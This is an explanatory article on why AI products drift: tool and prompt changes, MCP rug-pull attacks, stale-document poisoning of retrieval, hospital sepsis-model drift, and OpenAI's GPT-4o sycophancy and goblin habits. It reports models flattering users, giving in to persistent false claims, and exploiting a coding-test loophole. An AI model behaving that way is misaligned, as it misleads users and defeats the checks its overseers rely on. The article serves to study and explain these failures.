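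The experiment used 20 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, each with several tools that could do the job equally well, and sampled each task 50 times. It ran five open-weight models with three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer service prompt of about 50 tokens. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt, the test detected no change in tool choice compared with the same model without a system prompt. The exception was Gemma-3-1B, whose tool-call format changed under the longest prompt. A comparable test of the models' text instead of their tool choices detected a change in 10 of the 15 combinations.

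This is compatible with the results on descriptions because the two experiments changed different things. Suppose the model gives tools A and B the scores *a* and *b*. At a temperature of 1, the sampling formula gives

P(B) / P(A) = exp(b − a)

(This is a simplification, because a tool's name can span several tokens.) The boastful sentence in one description made GPT-4.1 use that tool about 7.5 times as often as an otherwise identical tool, which corresponds to raising *b* by about 2 without changing *a*. "You are a helpful assistant" doesn't favor either tool. If it moves both scores by the same amount, *b* − *a* stays the same and the choice is unaffected.

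*AgentProv* was also designed to remove the influences that Faghih and colleagues had measured. It randomised the order of the tools and matched their descriptions in length and structure, so the model's trained preferences could show more clearly.

In many products the tools do different jobs, which makes the model's choice between them more stable. If a customer asks about an order and the order lookup leads a web search by 5 points, the model chooses the lookup 99.3 percent of the time. Adding a boast worth 2 points to the web search's description would reduce that only to 95.3 percent. If the choice were between two equally suitable search tools, adding the same boast to one tool's description would raise its share of the calls from 50 to 88 percent.

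The *AgentProv* result covers only five models, all with fewer than two billion parameters, and prompts that don't mention tools. A line such as "check our own help pages before searching the web" favours one tool, so it would probably change the choice. On one OpenRouter endpoint for Llama-3.2-3B, the host seemed to have added about 25 tokens to the prompt, and the tool choices did differ from the reference, though the host may also have changed something else.

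*AgentProv* also reports that the test still recognised all 12 models after the researchers paraphrased every tool description. As described, this shows that the test works with the new wording, but not that the models chose the same tools as they did under the old wording. Johnson and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence on that point. When they had a model reword all the system prompts and tool descriptions, average accuracy with structured calls went from 68.4 to 69.9 percent, although an average can hide changes on individual messages.

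A change that favours one tool over another is therefore riskier for a developer than a general change of tone. Adding a tool that overlaps with an existing one is such a change, even if nobody edits the prompt.

### Definitions that change after testing

A set of MCP tools can change after a developer has tested it. When an MCP server runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier can edit a description, add a parameter or remove a tool, and the harness will pass the new definitions to the model the next time it fetches them.

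Such changes are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,273 published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, suppliers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1 percent. In a separate sample of remote servers, the share that responded properly fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent over three months.

To measure the effect on agents, Liu and colleagues had a language model make typical changes to 123 servers and gave 12 models the same 201 tasks before and after. In one task, a tool for finding train tickets gained an optional minimum price parameter. Task performance fell by 13.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 14.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. The study used simulated changes because many old versions of real servers no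 longer run, so the size of the drop in practice is less certain than how often servers change.

According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of security threats to MCP, current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes, so developers may get no warning. A supplier, or someone who has taken over its server, can pass a review with harmless descriptions and replace them afterwards, an attack known as a rug pull. The public registry of servers offers little protection because it keeps no record of tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions in the registry and found that it tracks only each server's general description, software packages and network addresses.

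A developer can save the tool definitions used during testing and compare them with what the server sends now. This catches a new description but not a change in the tool's code. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed the same calls to MCP tools over 77 days and found seven tools whose behaviour had changed, while a check of the pinned versions showed no change.

Models don't reliably catch the resulting errors. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced the results of three kinds of tool with plausible but wrong ones and tested 14 models. On average, the models adopted the wrong result more than a third of the time for each kind of tool, and 68.0 percent of the time for web search. They often did so even on questions they answered correctly without a tool. If the shop's order service returned wrong delivery dates, the assistant would probably quote many of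 them to customers.

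## A hospital sepsis alarm: when the incoming data change

A system's outputs can also get worse when nobody has changed the model, the prompts or the tools, because the incoming data have changed. Data drift is a change over time in the inputs a system receives, or in how those inputs relate to the right answer. A well-documented case comes from US hospitals in 2020. The model was a small statistical one that produced a number instead of text, so the effect is easier to measure than in a chatbot.

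Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018, Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. They could choose the score that triggered an alert but had not trained the model, much like a developer who builds on someone else's language model.

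### The 2021 test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, across 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the threshold at 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 843 of which involved sepsis. It therefore caught 33 percent of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12 percent of its alerts were right (its precision).

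The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

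Part of the gap comes from different ways of identifying sepsis cases. Epic had used billing codes. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers called that method imprecise but said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The model's inputs are another likely cause. They included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect an infection. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of about 77,000 patients. The researchers thought the model might be picking up the clinicians' own suspicions. If so, it would do worse at a hospital where doctors place antibiotic orders at a different stage.

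### A new hospital or a later year

The Michigan result is mainly evidence that the model transferred poorly to a new site, since it was already performing badly before the pandemic. The model may also have become outdated, because the test took place several years after Epic collected its data.

To isolate the effect of the site, researchers have to compare hospitals over the same period. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes such a comparison, covering more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Patel and colleagues obtained the results for each hospital, and the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

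Researchers have to follow one hospital to isolate the effect of time. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) followed a Boston hospital using public records. Over a decade, the AUC of a neural network trained on the same kinds of input as Epic's model fell from 0.729 to 0.525. The network was built to imitate Epic's model but was a different type of model, so the result is evidence that such inputs can become less useful, but not of how quickly Epic's own model declined.

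A hospital can test the model on its own records before launch to find out whether it performs poorly there, but it has to keep testing after launch to detect any decline as the incoming data change.

### The alerts of spring 2020

When COVID-19 arrived, nurses at Michigan reported that they were getting too many sepsis alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts at Michigan and three other health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case.

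| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Some of the rise in the last row came from a drop in the number of patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 daily alerts would have amounted to 14 percent of the smaller total. The arrival of COVID-19 patients is the obvious explanation for the other 410 alerts a day.

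Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) call the alerts spurious and argue that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that decided to switch the alerts off. The alert counts can't confirm their explanation, because Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy.

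### Three kinds of drift

Let *x* stand for the inputs and *y* for the right answer. For the sepsis alarm, *x* is the patient's record and *y* is whether the patient develops sepsis. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines a dataset shift as a change in the joint distribution P(x, y), which can be written in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Sepsis alarm | Kettle shop |
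|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y given x) | More elderly patients arrive, with the usual risk for their records | More customers ask about warranties |
| Label shift | P(y), how common each answer is | P(x given y) | Sepsis becomes rarer but looks the same when it occurs | Fraudulent refund requests become rarer but read the same |
| Concept drift | P(y given x), the right answer for a given input | Often P(x) | A fever that used to suggest bacteria now often comes from a virus | The shop shortens its return limit, so the same question needs a new answer |

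These kinds of shift overlap. When sepsis becomes rarer, a patient with a given fever is also less likely to have sepsis, so label shift usually changes P(y | x) as well.

Label shift can ruin an alarm's precision while the model stays the same. If π is the share of stays with sepsis, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the share of other stays that trigger an alert, then

precision = s·π / (s·π + f·(1 − π))

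Michigan's figures from 2018 and 2019 give an *s* of 0.33, an *f* of 0.17 and a π of 6.6 percent. Suppose sepsis then fell to 2 percent of stays:

| Per 10,000 stays | Sepsis in 6.6% | Sepsis in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 660 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 218 | 66 |
| False alerts | 1,588 | 1,666 |
| All alerts | 1,806 | 1,732 |
| Precision | 12.1% | 3.8% |

The model still catches a third of the cases, and its AUC is unchanged. But a nurse who used to find one real case in about eight alerts now finds one in 26. The number of alerts falls by only 4 percent, so a manager tracking it would probably not notice.

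The pandemic clearly changed P(x). Whether it changed P(y | x) depends partly on what counts as sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) reported sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2 percent of COVID-positive hospitalisations at five Massachusetts hospitals. An alert for one of these patients is correct if the alarm is meant to detect sepsis of any cause, but false if it is meant to detect only bacterial sepsis, which antibiotics can treat.

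### Epic's revision

Epic started work on version 2 in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, with a definition of sepsis that matches the international consensus, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Hospitals can fine-tune this version on their own records, which addresses the problem of transfer.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and version 2 was better at every site. (Michigan was one of the four. It had gone back to using the original for alerts at some point after the 2020 pause.)

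The sites still differed a good deal. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get too many alerts. At that sensitivity, precision ranged from 13 to 26 percent. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUC but a precision of 20 percent, because sepsis occurred in only 1.8 percent of the encounters counted.

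Outside tests of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Patel and colleagues put the average at 0.65. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the reviewed studies concerned its first-generation models. That is a fair objection to judging version 2 by that average, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

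### Drift in language-model products

A chatbot's mix of users can change, as the hospitals' did. Finlayson and colleagues list common causes of drift in medicine, such as a city hospital taking over rural practices, or healthy people asking for tests after a celebrity's diagnosis. For the kettle shop, the cause might be a popular video about a faulty kettle. Suppose the assistant answers 98 percent of returns questions correctly but only 80 percent of warranty questions. If warranty questions rise from 10 to 40 percent of all questions, overall accuracy falls from 96.2 to 90.8 percent, even though the assistant is as accurate as before on each type.

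Retrieved documents are inputs too, as the posts in a thread were for Grok, and a large change in them can be almost harmless. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) compared the contents of ten software repositories in October 2024 and October 2025. The main one, LangChain, had lost 67 percent of its documents, but the later collection supported every key fact needed to answer 202 of 203 older programming questions, often because related projects had added similar material. A product that searched only LangChain's documents would probably have fared worse. The study treated the original answers as correct, so it couldn't detect cases where the right answer had changed.

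Old text that stays in the collection is more dangerous. Many search tools convert texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and retrieve the texts whose numbers are closest to those of the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from 30 days to 60. The two versions are almost equally close to a question about the policy, so closeness can't be used to identify the current one. The paper cites a system that tracks document versions and answered 90 percent of test questions correctly, compared with 58 percent for ordinary retrieval.

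Outdated text can lower a model's performance even when the model also has the current text. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built questions from facts that had changed on Wikipedia. When an outdated passage appeared beside the current one, performance fell by at least 20 percent, although the prompt included dates and told the models to prefer the latest information. These were open-weight models from 2024, but newer ones have similar trouble. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models web search and asked them about recent facts. The best, GPT-5.4, got 70.1 percent right.

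Hu and colleagues then examined the failures by giving the model only the pages that contained the answer and, if it succeeded, putting the other search results back. For the two best models, the most common fault was that conflicting pages misled them even though they had the right evidence. Choosing the newest page is not reliable either. For a question about who has won the most Album of the Year awards, a newer page may name Taylor Swift, who holds the record only among artists.

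An outdated document can even overturn an answer a model already knows. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as a withdrawn treatment recommendation. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without any document. With one outdated document and no instruction to trust it, a Llama model got 30 percent of these questions wrong and a Qwen model 37 percent. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised the rates to 66 and 75 percent. Many developers include such an instruction to stop a model from making things up. In a test with GPT-5.5, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

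The shop is in a worse position than these tests suggest, because a model has no prior knowledge of the shop's return policy to check an old page against. But stating in the page when the policy expires can help. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same document with two different current dates, one before and one after the advice had expired. Changing the current date alone made little difference. With an expiry date in the text, the larger Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. Ranking recent documents higher in the search reduced errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but only when the documents' dates were accurate. A shop that can't delete an old help page could therefore add a line such as "This limit applied to orders before March 1, 2026."

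### What drift monitors catch

Most drift monitors compare recent traffic with a reference period. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). A team sorts the data into categories, and if *p*ᵢ is the share of category *i* in the reference period and *q*ᵢ its share now, then

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

By convention, a value below 0.1 indicates a small change and one above 0.25 a large one. For text, the categories can be topics or languages. A team can also compare embeddings, or train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the requests have probably not changed much. Other monitors track outputs, such as the number of alerts, the length of answers or the rate of refusals.

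The PSI measures the size of a change and not the harm it does, as the cases above illustrate:

| Change | PSI | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty questions rise from 10% to 40% | 0.54 | Accuracy falls from 96.2% to 90.8% |
| LangChain's share of the documents falls from 25% to 9% | 0.19 | 202 of 203 questions keep full support |
| Patients with an alert rise from 9% to 21% | 0.12 | Nurses complain, and Michigan pauses the alerts |
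| Stays with an alert fall from 18.1% to 17.3% as sepsis becomes rarer | Below 0.001 | Precision falls from 12.1% to 3.8% |
| The shop shortens its return limit but leaves the help page alone | 0 | Answers that quote the limit are wrong |

In the last row, customers ask the same questions, the search returns the same page and the assistant gives the same answers. Only *y* has changed, and a monitor of inputs and outputs alone can't detect that. Replaying stored requests would show that the system hadn't changed, but the team would still have to compare the answers with the current policy.

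It often takes time to find out whether an output was right. The shop may learn of the error only when its returns department rejects a parcel. In hospitals, an alarm can also influence its own evaluation. The 2026 validation's definition of sepsis requires a culture order and doses of antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may prompt doctors to order both, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

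A monitor without access to outcomes is still useful as an early warning if the team responds to its alarms by checking some answers by hand. Reports from the people who use the system can reveal some of what the monitor misses. Nurses raised the problem at Michigan, and Finlayson and colleagues recommend making such reports easy to file and telling the people who file them what came of them.

Teams also have to keep their test answers up to date. When Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers in their question sets, they traced 86 percent of the errors to facts that had changed or web pages that no longer supported the answer. If the shop's test set still gives the old return limit, an assistant that quotes the new one will fail the test.

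## GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins: training rewards with side effects

Even if the prompt and the incoming data stay the same, a product's outputs can change because the vendor has trained the model further. OpenAI has described two cases in which training produced a habit the company didn't want. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. From late 2025, several generations of OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI traced both habits largely to reward signals, which are scores that determine which answers training makes more likely.

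### How reward signals add up

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. It first trains a model on examples of ideal answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next comes reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover questions such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a weight. It hasn't published the formula, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum:

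R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here *r*ₖ is the score from signal *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight.

The April update combined several changes, which were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but users sometimes also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". (Sycophancy is excessive agreement or praise.)

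Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this can happen even if each change looks good by itself. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model could give a frank or a flattering answer. The table shows how many points the flattering answer gains or loses relative to the frank one, after weighting.

| Training setup | Primary signal | User feedback | Other changes | Total |
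|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| With user feedback only | −5 | +3 | 0 | −2 |
| With the other changes only | −5 | 0 | +3 | −2 |
| With everything | −5 | +3 | +3 | +1 |

The frank answer still scores higher with either change alone, so a team that tests the changes separately finds no problem. When both changes are made, the flattering answer scores one point higher and training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the primary signal is unchanged. Anthropic's tests of single prompt lines could miss combined effects for the same reason.

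### Why the tests passed

OpenAI also tested the combined model before launch. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. No evaluation used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, and the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Tests for sycophancy already existed by then. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews early work in which larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer.

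OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. The users seemed to like it, but the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward for those same ratings. A model trained to earn approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are honest, so the result was weaker evidence than it looked. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

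Some of the experts who tried the model before launch reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good metrics, launched the model, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since promised to let such impressions block a launch. That may be sensible, but this case alone doesn't show how reliable they are, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out fine.

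### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" in a post quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

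Outsiders at first blamed the old prompt. Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old one included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", much like the tone-matching line in Grok's prompt, and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, also wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. A line that was already there can't by itself explain a change that began on April 24. It could still have made the flattery worse if the updated model responded to it differently, but OpenAI has published no test of that.

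Anyone using ChatGPT that weekend could see the flattery, but the explanation for it relies on OpenAI's own account. The company hasn't published the weights of its reward signals or the results of removing each change in turn. It calls its diagnosis an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part".

### Counting goblins

The second habit took months to attract serious attention. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the check included "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had seen a few of them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company wasn't especially alarmed. It gives no absolute rates, so the words may still have been rare.

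With GPT-5.4, the increase was larger, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. This setting added a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. To compare the rate of mentions under Nerdy with the rate elsewhere, divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

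(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average response without that personality. Training may not explain all of the difference, because the prompt itself encouraged playful language and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more often about fantasy games.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how large the differences were. The smallest number of datasets that fits the percentage is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If creature words made no difference to the score and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would favour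 creatures only about 1.3 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, so the signal may have rewarded the playfulness rather than the goblins themselves.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. If mentions triple in both groups, for instance, the ratio of 78 between them stays the same. The increase per response is much smaller without the Nerdy prompt, but it affects 39 times as many responses.

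OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. This is plausible, but another reward that applied under every prompt could also have raised both rates together. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward would test the conclusion more directly, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

### The feedback loop

Vendors reuse some of what their models write as training material, which can carry a habit into the next model. OpenAI describes five steps:

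1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic, such as "goblin".
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers the model writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model produces the tic even more readily.

By step 4, the examples no longer need the Nerdy prompt or the original reward to have an effect. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

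OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Retiring the personality reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4. The other two measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

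After employees noticed the habit while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt that forbade talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. The public learned of it before OpenAI explained the habit, because OpenAI had posted the prompt on GitHub, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported.

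OpenAI's article includes a command that deletes every line mentioning goblins from these instructions and starts Codex with the rest. Outsiders can compare Codex's output with and without those lines to measure how strong the habit is and how well the instruction suppresses it. They can't use this comparison to check where the habit came from, because the training data and reward scores remain private.

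### An outside experiment with goblins

Zhao, Wu and colleagues were inspired by the goblins to study when a habit trained under one prompt spreads to others (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, 2026). They trained small open-weight models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, with the same system prompt in every example, and then counted mentions of goblins in the models' answers under different prompts.

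How far the habit spread depended heavily on the prompt used in training. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1 percent of answers under that prompt and 50.5 percent under others. When the training prompt described an unusual persona, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt. One such persona used the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt almost word for word, and after training with it, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

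Earlier training could remove the gap. The table shows how often models mentioned goblins after different sequences of goblin training, averaged over three persona prompts.

| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

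The model had already reached much of the final 68.0 percent rate after the first stage. The second stage used only the persona prompt, but it still raised the rate under other prompts by about 22 points. Without the first stage, the same training had almost no effect under other prompts.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt, so training that changes this character has widespread effects. In their tests, habits spread more when the model's internal state under the training prompt was closer to its state with no system prompt (the correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other).

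This supports part of OpenAI's account. Once goblins had entered the general fine-tuning data, further training under a persona could easily make them more common everywhere. It is less clear whether rewards under the Nerdy prompt would have spread them without such data, because persona training alone did not do so in the small models. But OpenAI used reinforcement learning on far larger models, so its results may differ.

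Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy that vendors could use during training, which penalizes any change in the model's answers under the default prompt. For Qwen3-4B, trained under the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 percent, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly.

### Prompt patches for trained habits

The flattery appeared within two days and affected conversations on almost any subject. Users noticed it at once, and OpenAI had an earlier version to restore. Mentions of goblins built up over several models, and a single one in an answer could seem charming. They were easy to measure once someone thought to count them, but by then they were in the training data for the next model, so restoring the previous version would not have removed them.

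In both cases OpenAI edited the prompt as a stopgap. A prompt edit is quick, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the habit can return wherever the prompt is missing. For example, the line about creatures in Codex's prompt has no effect when a developer uses GPT-5.5 in another product. The edit also has to describe the habit. OpenAI could list the creatures because it had searched its data for them, but there is no similar list of words for flattery.

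OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts have "a more limited impact" than changes in training. OpenAI gives no figures for how much its emergency prompt reduced GPT-4o's flattery. That prompt was in place for only about a day before OpenAI restored the earlier model, which also ran with an adjusted prompt, so the effects of changing the prompt and changing the model are hard to separate.

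The effect of a patch can vary greatly between trained habits. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept every harmful request. An instruction to refuse such requests lowered its acceptance rate from 100 to 26.2 percent, while the original model's rate was 0 percent. They trained another model on coding problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. It exploited the loophole in 41.8 percent of answers with no system prompt and in 53.6 percent when the prompt told it not to. The difference is within the variation between training runs, so the prohibition had no measurable benefit.

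Prompts against flattery have mixed results and can have side effects. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models in ten-turn conversations with simulated users who kept pressing for the answer they wanted. The models either gave in or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive of what the user was going through. On a test that measured only sycophancy, the cold responses would score as an improvement.

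In *BrokenMath* (2025), a test of sycophancy in mathematical proofs, telling a model to check the problem before solving it lowered the sycophancy rate only from 55.5 to 43.7 percent in one comparison. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), telling models "Do not be sycophantic" and warning them about the user's premise left sycophancy largely unchanged in some models and increased it in others.

### Flattery in later models

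To reduce flattery in GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. On OpenAI's offline test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers became 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users. OpenAI made these measurements itself and doesn't say whether the offline test used the same scoring method as the training. If it did, the improvement on that test may partly come from the model learning to get better scores from that method, rather than from becoming less sycophantic.

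An outside test also found a large improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) used 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user brought up conspiracy theories, delusions or grand pseudoscientific ideas. In the ChatGPT interface, human graders found about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn from GPT-4o as from GPT-5. The average intensity of flattery was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5, but GPT-5 still rarely contradicted the user. The study covered only 56 conversations, and one API endpoint's behaviour reversed within two months even though its name stayed the same.

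Newer models still give in when a user keeps arguing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user argue for a false claim or a stereotype for up to 25 turns, adapting each message to the model's last reply. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model had endorsed the user's position by the 5th and the 25th turn.

| Model | False claim, 5 turns | False claim, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
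|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The figures for false claims include a few cases (2 to 8 percent) in which the model never gave the right answer in the first place. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the later columns resemble a stress test more than ordinary use. Not knowing the right answer explains little of the result. Where Tang and colleagues could read the model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the analysed turns where the model gave in.

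Training against flattery may also have worked too narrowly. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about choices with no right answer, such as what to name a cat. Compared with the neutral question "Is Willow the better choice?", older models tended to agree more often with "Willow is the better choice, right?" In five of six model families, the newest releases agreed less often. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average and went up in 105 of 106 models. Parikh can't tell what caused the resistance to "right?", but notes that if vendors trained against that phrasing, a test that uses it would make the problem look solved.

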